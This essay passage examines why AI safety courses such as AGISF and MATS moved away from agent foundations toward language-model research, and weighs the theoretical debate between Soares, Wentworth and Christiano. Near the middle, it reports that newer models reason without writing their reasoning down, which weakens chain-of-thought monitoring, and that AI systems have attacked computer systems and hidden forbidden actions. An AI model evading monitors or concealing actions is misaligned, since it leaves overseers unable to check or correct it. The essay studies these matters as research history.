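EA Cambridge surveyed participants after the summer 2021 round of AGISF, and 83 of the 168 replied. A few said the readings felt very "philosophical" or abstract and suggested adding some current issues in machine learning. The organisers didn't report how many said this. Respondents rated the readings 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.7 for the exercises, so there was no general dissatisfaction with abstract texts.

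Participants also listed what still confused them, often mentioning mesa-optimizers, inner and outer alignment, iterated amplification and debate, none of which counts as agent foundations in this report. Over the next year Ngo replaced the theoretical paper on mesa-optimizers with experiments on game-playing agents, and added a reading on a problem with debate. These changes fit the survey responses well, but they also fit the first explanation, because the experiments were new. Ngo had changed a reading after a former participant raised a concern, so he was willing to act on feedback, but he didn't say that the survey prompted the later revisions.

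The course also influenced participants' interests. One respondent to the 2021 survey credited it with showing them the importance of "OpenAI-style safety research, as opposed to MIRI style". Even a syllabus with few readings on language models could make someone more interested in prosaic alignment, and so more likely to want a technical course next.

Later participants had different complaints, and some wanted more argument about the risk and less engineering. When Clifford asked in *Thread* for reflections on AGISF, one participant had hoped for more on whether AI really was an existential risk but found little. Another wanted more counterarguments to the classical case, and doubted that people trying to assess the risk needed to study adversarial techniques for scalable oversight.

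Experienced researchers seem to have had a clearer preference. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory safety readings to 28 people who had published at major machine-learning conferences. These participants preferred technical pieces written for a machine-learning audience to philosophical ones. This is unsurprising, and most of the readings were aimed at people like them. The study appeared in December 2022, too late to influence that year's courses.

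### Ease of teaching

Code gives a learner quick feedback. MLAB participants could tell at once whether the image classifier they had written worked. Someone who proposes a definition of an agent needs another person who knows the subject to look for flaws in it. A bootcamp for 40 people can therefore run on exercises and a few assistants, while research training in agent foundations needs a lot of expert attention.

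The contrast is weaker for the mathematics that the research builds on. Garrabrant's fixed-point exercises, which Ngo suggested as a project, break a hard subject into steps that a student can check. One exercise starts with a row of blue and green dots, with blue at the left end and green at the right. The student has to show that the colour changes an odd number of times along the row, which is true because an even number of changes would bring the colour back to blue.

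The same idea leads to a theorem about fixed points. Suppose a continuous function f turns every number from 0 to 1 into a number in that range. Colour x blue if f(x) is greater than x, and green if it is smaller. Unless 0 or 1 is itself a fixed point, 0 is blue and 1 is green. The colour has to change somewhere in between, and because f has no jumps, f(x) = x at that point.

Short introductions existed too, including the ten-minute posts on logical induction and finite factored sets that Ngo assigned in late 2022. But a student who could prove the theorem above still had no obvious series of slightly harder exercises leading to an open research problem about embedded agents. A bootcamp participant who had built GPT-2, by contrast, could go straight on to interpretability experiments on the same model.

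Two remarks suggest that a lack of good texts shaped AGISF. One of its organisers later recalled that the team often found that nobody had written a paper explaining a concept they wanted to teach. Ngo called finding a satisfactory reading "the bottleneck" in the comments on his October 2021 announcement, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*. But he was discussing whether advanced AI would have goals, and the organiser was speaking generally, so applying either remark to agent foundations is an inference.

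After BlueDot removed the agent foundations unit in 2024, a commenter who was thinking of creating a course on conceptual alignment called the decision reasonable. The commenter suspected that most beginners would gain little from the unit and that many would wonder why they had to study it. This was an outsider's guess rather than BlueDot's explanation. The commenter's course would have drawn on MIRI's guide, Alignment 201, Wentworth's training and several other sources, so there was plenty of material for an advanced course.

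### Jobs, money and timelines

In its review of the summer 2021 round, EA Cambridge noted that AI safety jobs were scarce. The organisers considered telling participants that gaining machine-learning skills was a valuable early-career step for people who couldn't yet get a safety job. Someone with those skills could work at an ordinary technology company in the meantime, a fallback that studying logical uncertainty didn't offer. Mukobi's guide, which he based partly on what employers told him they wanted, is the most direct evidence that jobs influenced what people studied.

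Money explains less of the shift, at least at first. MIRI, the leading organisation in agent foundations, was not short of funds when AGISF began. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. However, this money paid for research rather than courses.

Shorter timelines are a reason to prefer research that could produce results soon. They were part of MIRI's reason for giving up its 2017 project, and by 2023 Yudkowsky had said that too little time remained for agent foundations to have much impact. The commenter who defended BlueDot's 2024 decision also mentioned shorter timelines.

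AGISF's 2022 revisions show little sign of this reasoning. In both October 2021 and late 2022, Ngo assigned the same forecast of how much computing power it would take to train networks as large as the human brain to do highly impactful tasks. Both times, he wrote in the same words that such training would probably become feasible within four decades, though the estimate was very uncertain. His notes add that most of the course didn't depend on strong claims about when AGI would arrive. ChatGPT can't have prompted much of the change either, since it came out on 30 November 2022, after both runs of MLAB and probably after most of Ngo's revisions. It is a better explanation for the courses of 2023 and later.

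### Did syllabuses follow the research?

If teachers assigned whatever researchers were producing, the mix of readings should resemble the mix of publications. In *Researching Alignment Research*, which began as an AI Safety Camp project, Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) measured the mix of publications. They analysed 707 academic papers and 2,138 posts collected from the Alignment Forum in March 2022.

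They first used SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers, to convert each title and abstract into a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so one can treat each text as a point in space and measure how far apart two of them are. A second program, UMAP, squeezed these points into fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The researchers then divided the points into groups with a method called k-means, which looks for the k group centres that make

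Σ (distance from each text to the centre of its group)²

as small as possible. This total always falls as the number of groups goes up, so they looked for the point where adding another group stopped helping much, and settled on five.

The method doesn't name the groups it produces, so Kirchner and colleagues skimmed the texts, looked at who had written most of them, and labelled the groups agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Tool alignment concerns systems that turn an input into an output without acting in the world, and their typical example is a large language model. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also places interpretability and scalable oversight in this group, and puts agent foundations, natural abstractions and work on agents' incentives under foundations.

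Sorting AGISF's core readings by the same descriptions allows a rough comparison.

| | Publications to early 2022 | AGISF, October 2021 | AGISF, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 988 of 2,845 (35%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Tool alignment | 593 of 2,845 (21%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |

In October 2021 the syllabus gave tool alignment about the same share as the literature did. That share later grew partly because of papers that appeared after Kirchner and colleagues had collected their data, so Ngo seems to have followed new research on tool alignment fairly closely. If he had given agent foundations a share in proportion to its literature, the October 2021 syllabus would have had about ten readings on it. It had two, or four if the two parts of *Risks from Learned Optimization* are counted as foundations. A shortage of writing on agent foundations therefore can't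 explain its small place in AGISF.

Several features of the data exaggerate the gap. Kirchner and colleagues report in *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, a shorter version of the study, that most foundations work appeared on the Alignment Forum and that a few prolific authors wrote an unusually large share of it. A short post counted as much as a long paper, which they acknowledged favours questions that are easy to write about. They also found that foundations research had little connection with more applied work, although it included most of the field's seminal texts. A teacher who wanted each week to build on the last would have had trouble fitting much of it in.

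The collection of papers had a more serious gap. Kirchner and colleagues had started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020, and their figures showed academic publications falling in recent years, which looked wrong. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and used it to search for missing ones. With those added, the figures showed rapid growth instead. The original totals therefore leave out many papers from the years when research on language models was expanding. If the search had doubled the number of academic papers, and none of the new ones had been on foundations, the foundations share would have fallen from 35% to 28%, still four times its share of the AGISF core in October 2021.

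## Was the shift away from agent foundations a mistake?

Some researchers think the field made a serious mistake by moving towards language models, and that its courses contributed. Their argument has four premises:

- Methods that work on present models may fail on far more capable ones.
- Only better theory would reveal this in time.
- Courses and mentorship programmes steer newcomers towards problems on which they can make quick progress.
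- The field therefore neglects the hardest part of alignment.

People can accept some of these premises without the others. Paul Christiano, for instance, agrees that few researchers work on the most important problems, but he expects experiments to reveal a lot about them. Evidence since 2022 gives some support to the premise about methods failing and much less to the one about courses.

### Will present methods keep working?

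In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth started from a deliberately crude plan, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. RLHF is one version of this plan, which has two faults. People sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the system learns to produce whatever looks good to them. The system may also learn a goal that fits the labels only in situations like those in its training. Similarly, evolution gave humans desires that usually led to children, until people invented contraception.

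Either fault might do little harm in a weak system, but Wentworth expected both to become serious in a powerful one because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. He illustrated it with a story about a Soviet nail factory, which made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number produced, then nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

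Nate Soares gave a more specific reason for pessimism in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expected that an AI system would at some point take a "sharp left turn", quickly becoming capable in many new areas without its good behaviour carrying over to them. Much of what humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and Soares thought an advanced AI would likewise gain many abilities outside its training. Its trainers might then have no easy way to correct it.

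Soares went through other people's proposals with this in mind. One was to train one network to report the knowledge encoded in another. He compared this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scanner might decode vision very well, then become nearly useless once one species invented language and started doing abstract mathematics. Another proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful. He replied that nobody knew how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. Soares wrote most of these exchanges as imaginary conversations, and admitted he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals.

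Christiano had disputed much of this picture about three weeks earlier, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He saw nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require a sudden jump from low to high intelligence. Developers could keep training a system as it gradually improved. He also thought animal breeding was a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape the training. He thought humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He expected the breeding to stop working eventually, but plausibly only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

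Christiano shared some of Wentworth's concerns. He thought there was probably no fixed reward that people would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent system to pursue as hard as possible, which is close to Wentworth's point about Goodhart's law. He put most of his hope in rewards that become more sophisticated as the system becomes smarter.

Developers can look for signs of bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but there is now some evidence that this method gets weaker as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakening matters more because AI systems have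 attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

The critics would have expected a decline like this, but Soares described a sudden failure, and this decline has been gradual enough for developers to measure. He might reply that he never expected much warning. In 2022 he complained about people who planned to change their minds if language models proved unusually hard to train on ethical questions, because his view didn't imply that they would be. His position is consistent, but it means several more years of gradual change would do little to show whether he was right.

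### Does it take theory to find out?

Wentworth's remedy for Goodhart's law was to look for what he called True Names. A True Name is a mathematical definition of a concept that stays accurate however hard someone optimises against it. To show that such definitions exist, he described engineers who want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They might make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one. A clever eavesdropper could still learn something, because correlation detects only one kind of relationship. The engineers should instead aim for zero mutual information, which measures everything that one signal reveals about another:

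I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, since the leak is the same for −1 as for 1. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows X exactly, and one who picks up a 1 has ruled out 0. The mutual information is ⅔ log₂(3/2) + ⅓ log₂ 3, or about 0.92 bits, out of 1.58 bits in X. If the mutual information were zero, no analysis of the radio signal would help the eavesdropper.

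Wentworth wanted equally reliable definitions of goals, optimisation, abstraction, and either human values or something that points to them. With a good enough definition of a goal, researchers could inspect a trained network for goals that nobody intended. This is a reasonable hope, but even a perfect definition protects only against what it covers. For example, a device that leaks no information by radio can still leak it through its power cable. To know whether a theorem about agents applies to a particular AI system, researchers would have to study that system. Wentworth himself thought the real test of a definition was both mathematical and empirical.

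He also conceded that people sometimes succeed without the theory. Competitive markets produced good nails before economists could describe them mathematically, and the one-time pad, a method of encryption, was secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times. With a very powerful AI, they might not notice a mistake until it was too late to fix.

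Christiano thought this confused two claims. He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but rejected the claim that they can't learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers had small models of alignment failures to study and standards for interpretability that they couldn't yet meet. He thought they could also investigate in advance whether a system might behave well only to deceive its trainers. However, he expected companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure wouldn't force them to solve it, and some of the most general questions would depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

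The history of the field gives some support to both sides. Hubinger and colleagues described how a network could learn the wrong goal before anyone ran the coin experiments that AGISF later assigned. A researcher defending mathematical safety research in 2023 cited goal misgeneralisation and interpretability work meant to detect deception as examples of foundational work guiding machine-learning research. A critic replied that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law was conceptual, not mathematical, so it was poor evidence that more mathematics would help. The researcher answered that people had called nearly all such work mathematical AI safety five to seven years earlier.

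The critic's distinction matters for judging courses. The paper by Hubinger and colleagues did not rely on a theory of ideal agents. If the most useful predictions came from reasoning about trained networks, a course could drop decision theory and still teach people to think ahead. AGISF taught less of this kind of reasoning after Ngo moved that paper out of the core readings, which may have been a bigger loss than having one fewer reading on MIRI's approach.

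Some people doubted that any kind of theory would solve alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way. It was criticising Christiano's later research, which tried to formalise heuristic arguments. So the disagreement wasn't simply between theorists who worry about powerful AI and experimenters who don't.

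Agent foundations also lacks an agreed test of success. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes the field as not really science, in which a theory has to match observations, and not really mathematics, in which theorems follow from axioms and needn't describe anything real. One commenter appreciated the post's attempt to explain the field but was "deeply unsatisfied" by the explanation. If experienced readers still have trouble seeing what the research is trying to do, a beginner with half an hour probably will too.

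### Was there enough time?

Even Soares didn't expect agent foundations to succeed soon. He thought that, at the previous decade's rate of progress, research like Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's would take a century to explain minds well enough for people to align them. He wondered what would happen if fifty people did such research instead of three to six. If progress rose in proportion to the number of people, it would take 6 to 12 years. Research rarely works like that, and Soares suggested only that early breakthroughs might lead to others, or that one of the fifty might find the idea that made the remaining problems solvable.

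Soares's better argument was about variety. He didn't expect Wentworth's work on natural abstractions to succeed, but he thought it was at least aimed at the right problem. He would have started to feel hopeful if 200 people had been pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas of that kind. If each agenda had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with about 4% for four agendas. The independence matters because agendas that rest on the same mistaken assumption would all fail.

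People who expected powerful AI within a few years often drew the opposite conclusion, that foundational research had become less urgent because it couldn't finish in time. One response in the 2023 defence of mathematical research was that timelines are uncertain, and that short ones make every approach less likely to succeed. Regulation, limited deployment and human oversight might also keep roughly human-level systems under control for a decade or two, but much more capable systems would still need a solution after that. Finally, language-model safety was no longer badly short of money, and many mathematicians would be less useful training networks, so supporting their work on foundations didn't take much away from more urgent research.

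A mathematician working on a different part of AI safety described the problem as a series of waves, in which dealing with each one gives a chance to face the next. Physicists came to rely on abstract mathematics when they studied scales too small for ordinary intuition. Alignment researchers might similarly need a theory of agents when AI systems become too capable for present intuitions to help much.

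These are good reasons to keep some people working on agent foundations, but they don't show that most beginners should study it, because a field can need fifty specialists without needing every newcomer to train as one.

### Do programmes steer people towards easier problems?

There is less disagreement about what people choose to work on. Soares thought most newcomers ended up doing research that had little to do with the hardest problems. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he gave "figure out how to aim optimization" as an example of a central problem that almost nobody was working on. Christiano agreed that many projects made no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people tend to choose the most tractable research.

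Wentworth tried to explain why in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared researchers to a man who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his main example, two graduates, Alice and Bob, join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, realises that she isn't getting anywhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, produces small but tangible results, and keeps going. Funders can see Bob's results much more easily than they can judge whether those results will matter, so they continue to support him.

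A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones, and that each year 80% of those still working on hard problems give up, compared with 20% of those on easier ones. After two years, 2 people are left on hard problems (50 × 0.2²) and 32 on easier ones (50 × 0.8²), so 94% of those remaining work on easier problems. If courses had persuaded 75 of the 100 to start on hard problems, 3 people would be left on those and 16 on easier ones, so the share on easier problems would still be 84%. A different syllabus would help a little, but most of the imbalance would come from the difference in how many people give up.

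Wentworth also described a researcher called Carol, who briefly notices the hardest part of her problem, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier without quite deciding to. She then finds a justification, or relies on friends who treat her work as useful.

Wentworth's example of a hard problem, eliciting latent knowledge, concerns trained networks. Soares also wanted more effort on interpretability, although he thought it would solve the central problem only if it succeeded far beyond its current aims. So the share of a syllabus devoted to agent foundations is a poor measure of how much a course covers what the critics consider the hard part. One critic's quick list of gaps in AGISF included the complexity of human values, how strange the results of optimisation can be, and how badly societies respond to new dangers, but not decision theory or logic. Several of the listed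 gaps are closer to the classical arguments than to agent foundations.

Wentworth mainly blamed recruitment rather than syllabuses, because effective altruism groups at universities brought in fairly typical science and engineering students. He thought progress on the core problems takes roughly the skill and knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate, though not necessarily the degree. He had tried training people himself and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. If he was right, bringing back a week on agent foundations would have made little difference.

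A commenter under the post put more of the blame on teaching. To the commenter, BlueDot's course seemed designed to send people to teams doing experimental alignment work at AI companies. The course had dropped its agent foundations unit, and three of the five items in a short introduction to why alignment is hard were about RLHF or a variant that uses AI feedback. The other two were an introduction to language models and a video. The commenter had drafted an alternative course and hoped Wentworth would take it over.

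Other readers disputed the diagnosis. A later reviewer accused Wentworth of getting MATS scholars' technical backgrounds wrong and of dismissing as streetlighting what was often a sensible choice to work on solvable problems. The reviewer also thought agent foundations was growing along with the rest of the field. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth praised, also objected to dismissing most of the field. The organiser thought research on overseeing AI through debate was vitally important, and that demonstrations of alarming behaviour probably influenced policy more than deep theory did. Another reviewer found the points about recruitment and about Carol insightful, but thought people could also do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

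Wentworth warned that he would mostly assume researchers were looking in the wrong place. His post is therefore a possible explanation for the field's failure rather than evidence of it.

### What did participants do afterwards?

The reported outcomes are far too limited to show that programmes steered people away from agent foundations. That would require knowing what participants went on to do and what they would have done otherwise.

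After AGISF's summer 2021 round, participants reported an average 10% increase in how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety. EA Cambridge asked for both the old and the new likelihood in one survey at the end of the course, because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest. But this method relies on participants remembering their earlier views, and people who enjoyed the course might overstate how much it changed them. Only about half of the participants filled in the survey. If the others hadn't changed their plans, the average increase would have been about 5%.

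The figure also covers AI safety careers of every kind, so it can't show whether the course steered people towards one subject, such as training language models, over another, such as logical induction. Some participants did go on to work at machine-learning laboratories or receive scholarships.

Redwood Research hired three of the 28 participants in its first bootcamp, along with three of the teaching assistants. It made an offer to a fourth participant, who took a job outside alignment. About two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start work immediately, which leaves about nine who could. If all four offers went to people in that group, more than 40% of the group got one. That is an impressive result for a three-week course, but Redwood had chosen the participants from a much larger number of applicants and then had three weeks to see how well they programmed. It might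 have hired the same people after a long interview.

In a reply to *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), a member of the MATS team cited two organisations that alumni had started, Jessica Rumbelow's Leap Labs and Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research. The team member added that the programme also aimed to prepare people for existing alignment organisations, and that some alumni had returned to academia, done independent research or gained skills in industry. These examples show that some alumni had prominent careers, but not how many did or whether they would have succeeded without the programme.

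Individual accounts come closer to showing that people changed what they studied. Thomas Larsen thought he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism if he hadn't joined MATS. In the other direction, a reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* said the essay motivated them to enter the field. Both may be right about themselves, but their accounts don't show how common such changes were.

The main difficulty in measuring a course's effect is selection. People apply because the subject interests them, organisers choose the applicants who seem most promising, and participants who lose interest are less likely to answer a survey. A former AGISF organiser accepted that this makes it impossible to know which of a participant's later steps the course caused.

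In 2023, BlueDot let cohorts choose between its agent foundations and governance units, so people who studied agent foundations were probably more interested in it beforehand. Randomly assigning the cohorts would have been a better test. Even then, if 2% of one group and 4% of the other later worked on agent foundations, the test would have needed about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. AGISF had 168 participants in summer 2021.

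### What would beginners gain from a week?

Even without that evidence, one can weigh the likely benefits and drawbacks. The commenter who defended BlueDot's decision to drop the unit may well have been right that most beginners would gain little from studying it, especially those without much mathematics.

However, the average participant may be the wrong person to consider. A 100-minute unit for 168 people takes 280 hours of their time. If it led one suitable person to spend a career on the subject, that person would work as many hours in seven weeks. But an optional session or a clear recommendation might reach the same person while taking less of everyone else's time, which organisers could use for something more people needed.

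Dropping the unit therefore seems defensible. A course that never explains why someone might doubt that success with present models will carry over to more capable ones is harder to defend. That argument takes much less time to teach than logical induction, and it matters just as much to people who plan to work on language models. Most participants would probably have gained more from thirty minutes on Soares's case for agent foundations, which AGISF had made optional by late 2022, followed by Christiano's reply, than from a sample of the field's results.

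### Too much attention to language models?

The open letter to MATS made a different objection, that newcomers were paying far too much attention to language models because they assumed that leading companies planned to align those models once and for all. It argued that the companies would instead use language models to do alignment research, and that this research would almost certainly come with new kinds of AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had predicted that within five years nobody would be using language models that generate text one token at a time. The letter said this "doesn't seem that crazy".

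Language models were still dominant in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were concerned about monitoring them. LeCun's prediction could still come true, because five years from the letter would be 2028, but what people learned about language models in 2022 has already been useful for four years.

The letter's writer complained that much alignment research already resembled philosophy more than science and relied too heavily on intuition. The writer proposed teaching more cognitive science and philosophy of science, and spending less time on machine-learning courses that taught people to build basic networks, but was not arguing for agent foundations. Someone replied that programming lets researchers run experiments quickly, which makes it harder to stay wrong, and that solving alignment for current systems would be excellent practice for later ones. The MATS team pointed out that it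 had already run several workshops on research strategy. The letter's writer then accepted that MATS seemed to be doing most of what they had asked for.

The objection is strongest against courses, such as REMIX, that taught the details of one kind of network. If developers abandoned transformers, knowing how GPT-2 identifies an indirect object might be of little use. But systems could still learn goals their trainers didn't intend, and people would still have to supervise work they can't judge. Much of AGISF's core was about these more general problems, so a change of architecture would affect it less than REMIX.

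### Interpretability and agent foundations since 2025

Part of what the bootcamps taught has already become less influential, though language models have not. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to working on problems that seemed directly important for AGI to go well, using experiments to measure their progress. The co-authors include Nanda and McDougall, whose courses had introduced newcomers to interpretability.

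A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. Its team had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

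Critics could see this as another case of researchers choosing problems because they are easier to study. Soares had hoped that some researchers would aim for an understanding deep enough to reshape an advanced AI's goals, and two leading teams have moved further from that ambition. But Anthropic also changed direction because it had real incidents to investigate, and those investigations often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A team that ignored such incidents to keep working on a complete theory would also neglect something important.

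A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a broader complaint, mainly about other parts of the field. The commenter said that a generation of safety researchers had come to think only about small improvements, and that many of them weren't even trying to solve alignment. Soares had written much the same in 2022, judging that most of the field, measured by hours worked, wasn't trying to solve the problems he expected to be fatal.

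Agent foundations has continued on a small scale outside the main courses. Orthogonal, an organisation devoted to it, started in 2023. ILIAD brought theorists together, and *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes Dovetail, a research group that uses mathematics to study the nature of AI agents. MATS still offered agent foundations as a stream subject in 2026, and that June people were still arguing about whether the field needed more empirical grounding. Interested newcomers can still find groups working on agent foundations, but that isn't evidence that the research will work.

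MIRI's change of plan may have made agent foundations look less promising than it is. A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that when MIRI essentially admitted defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. But Christiano, who disagreed with MIRI about a great deal, had already argued that its failure to find a formula for corrigibility was only weak evidence that the idea was unworkable. Society had put very little effort into alignment, and he thought MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.
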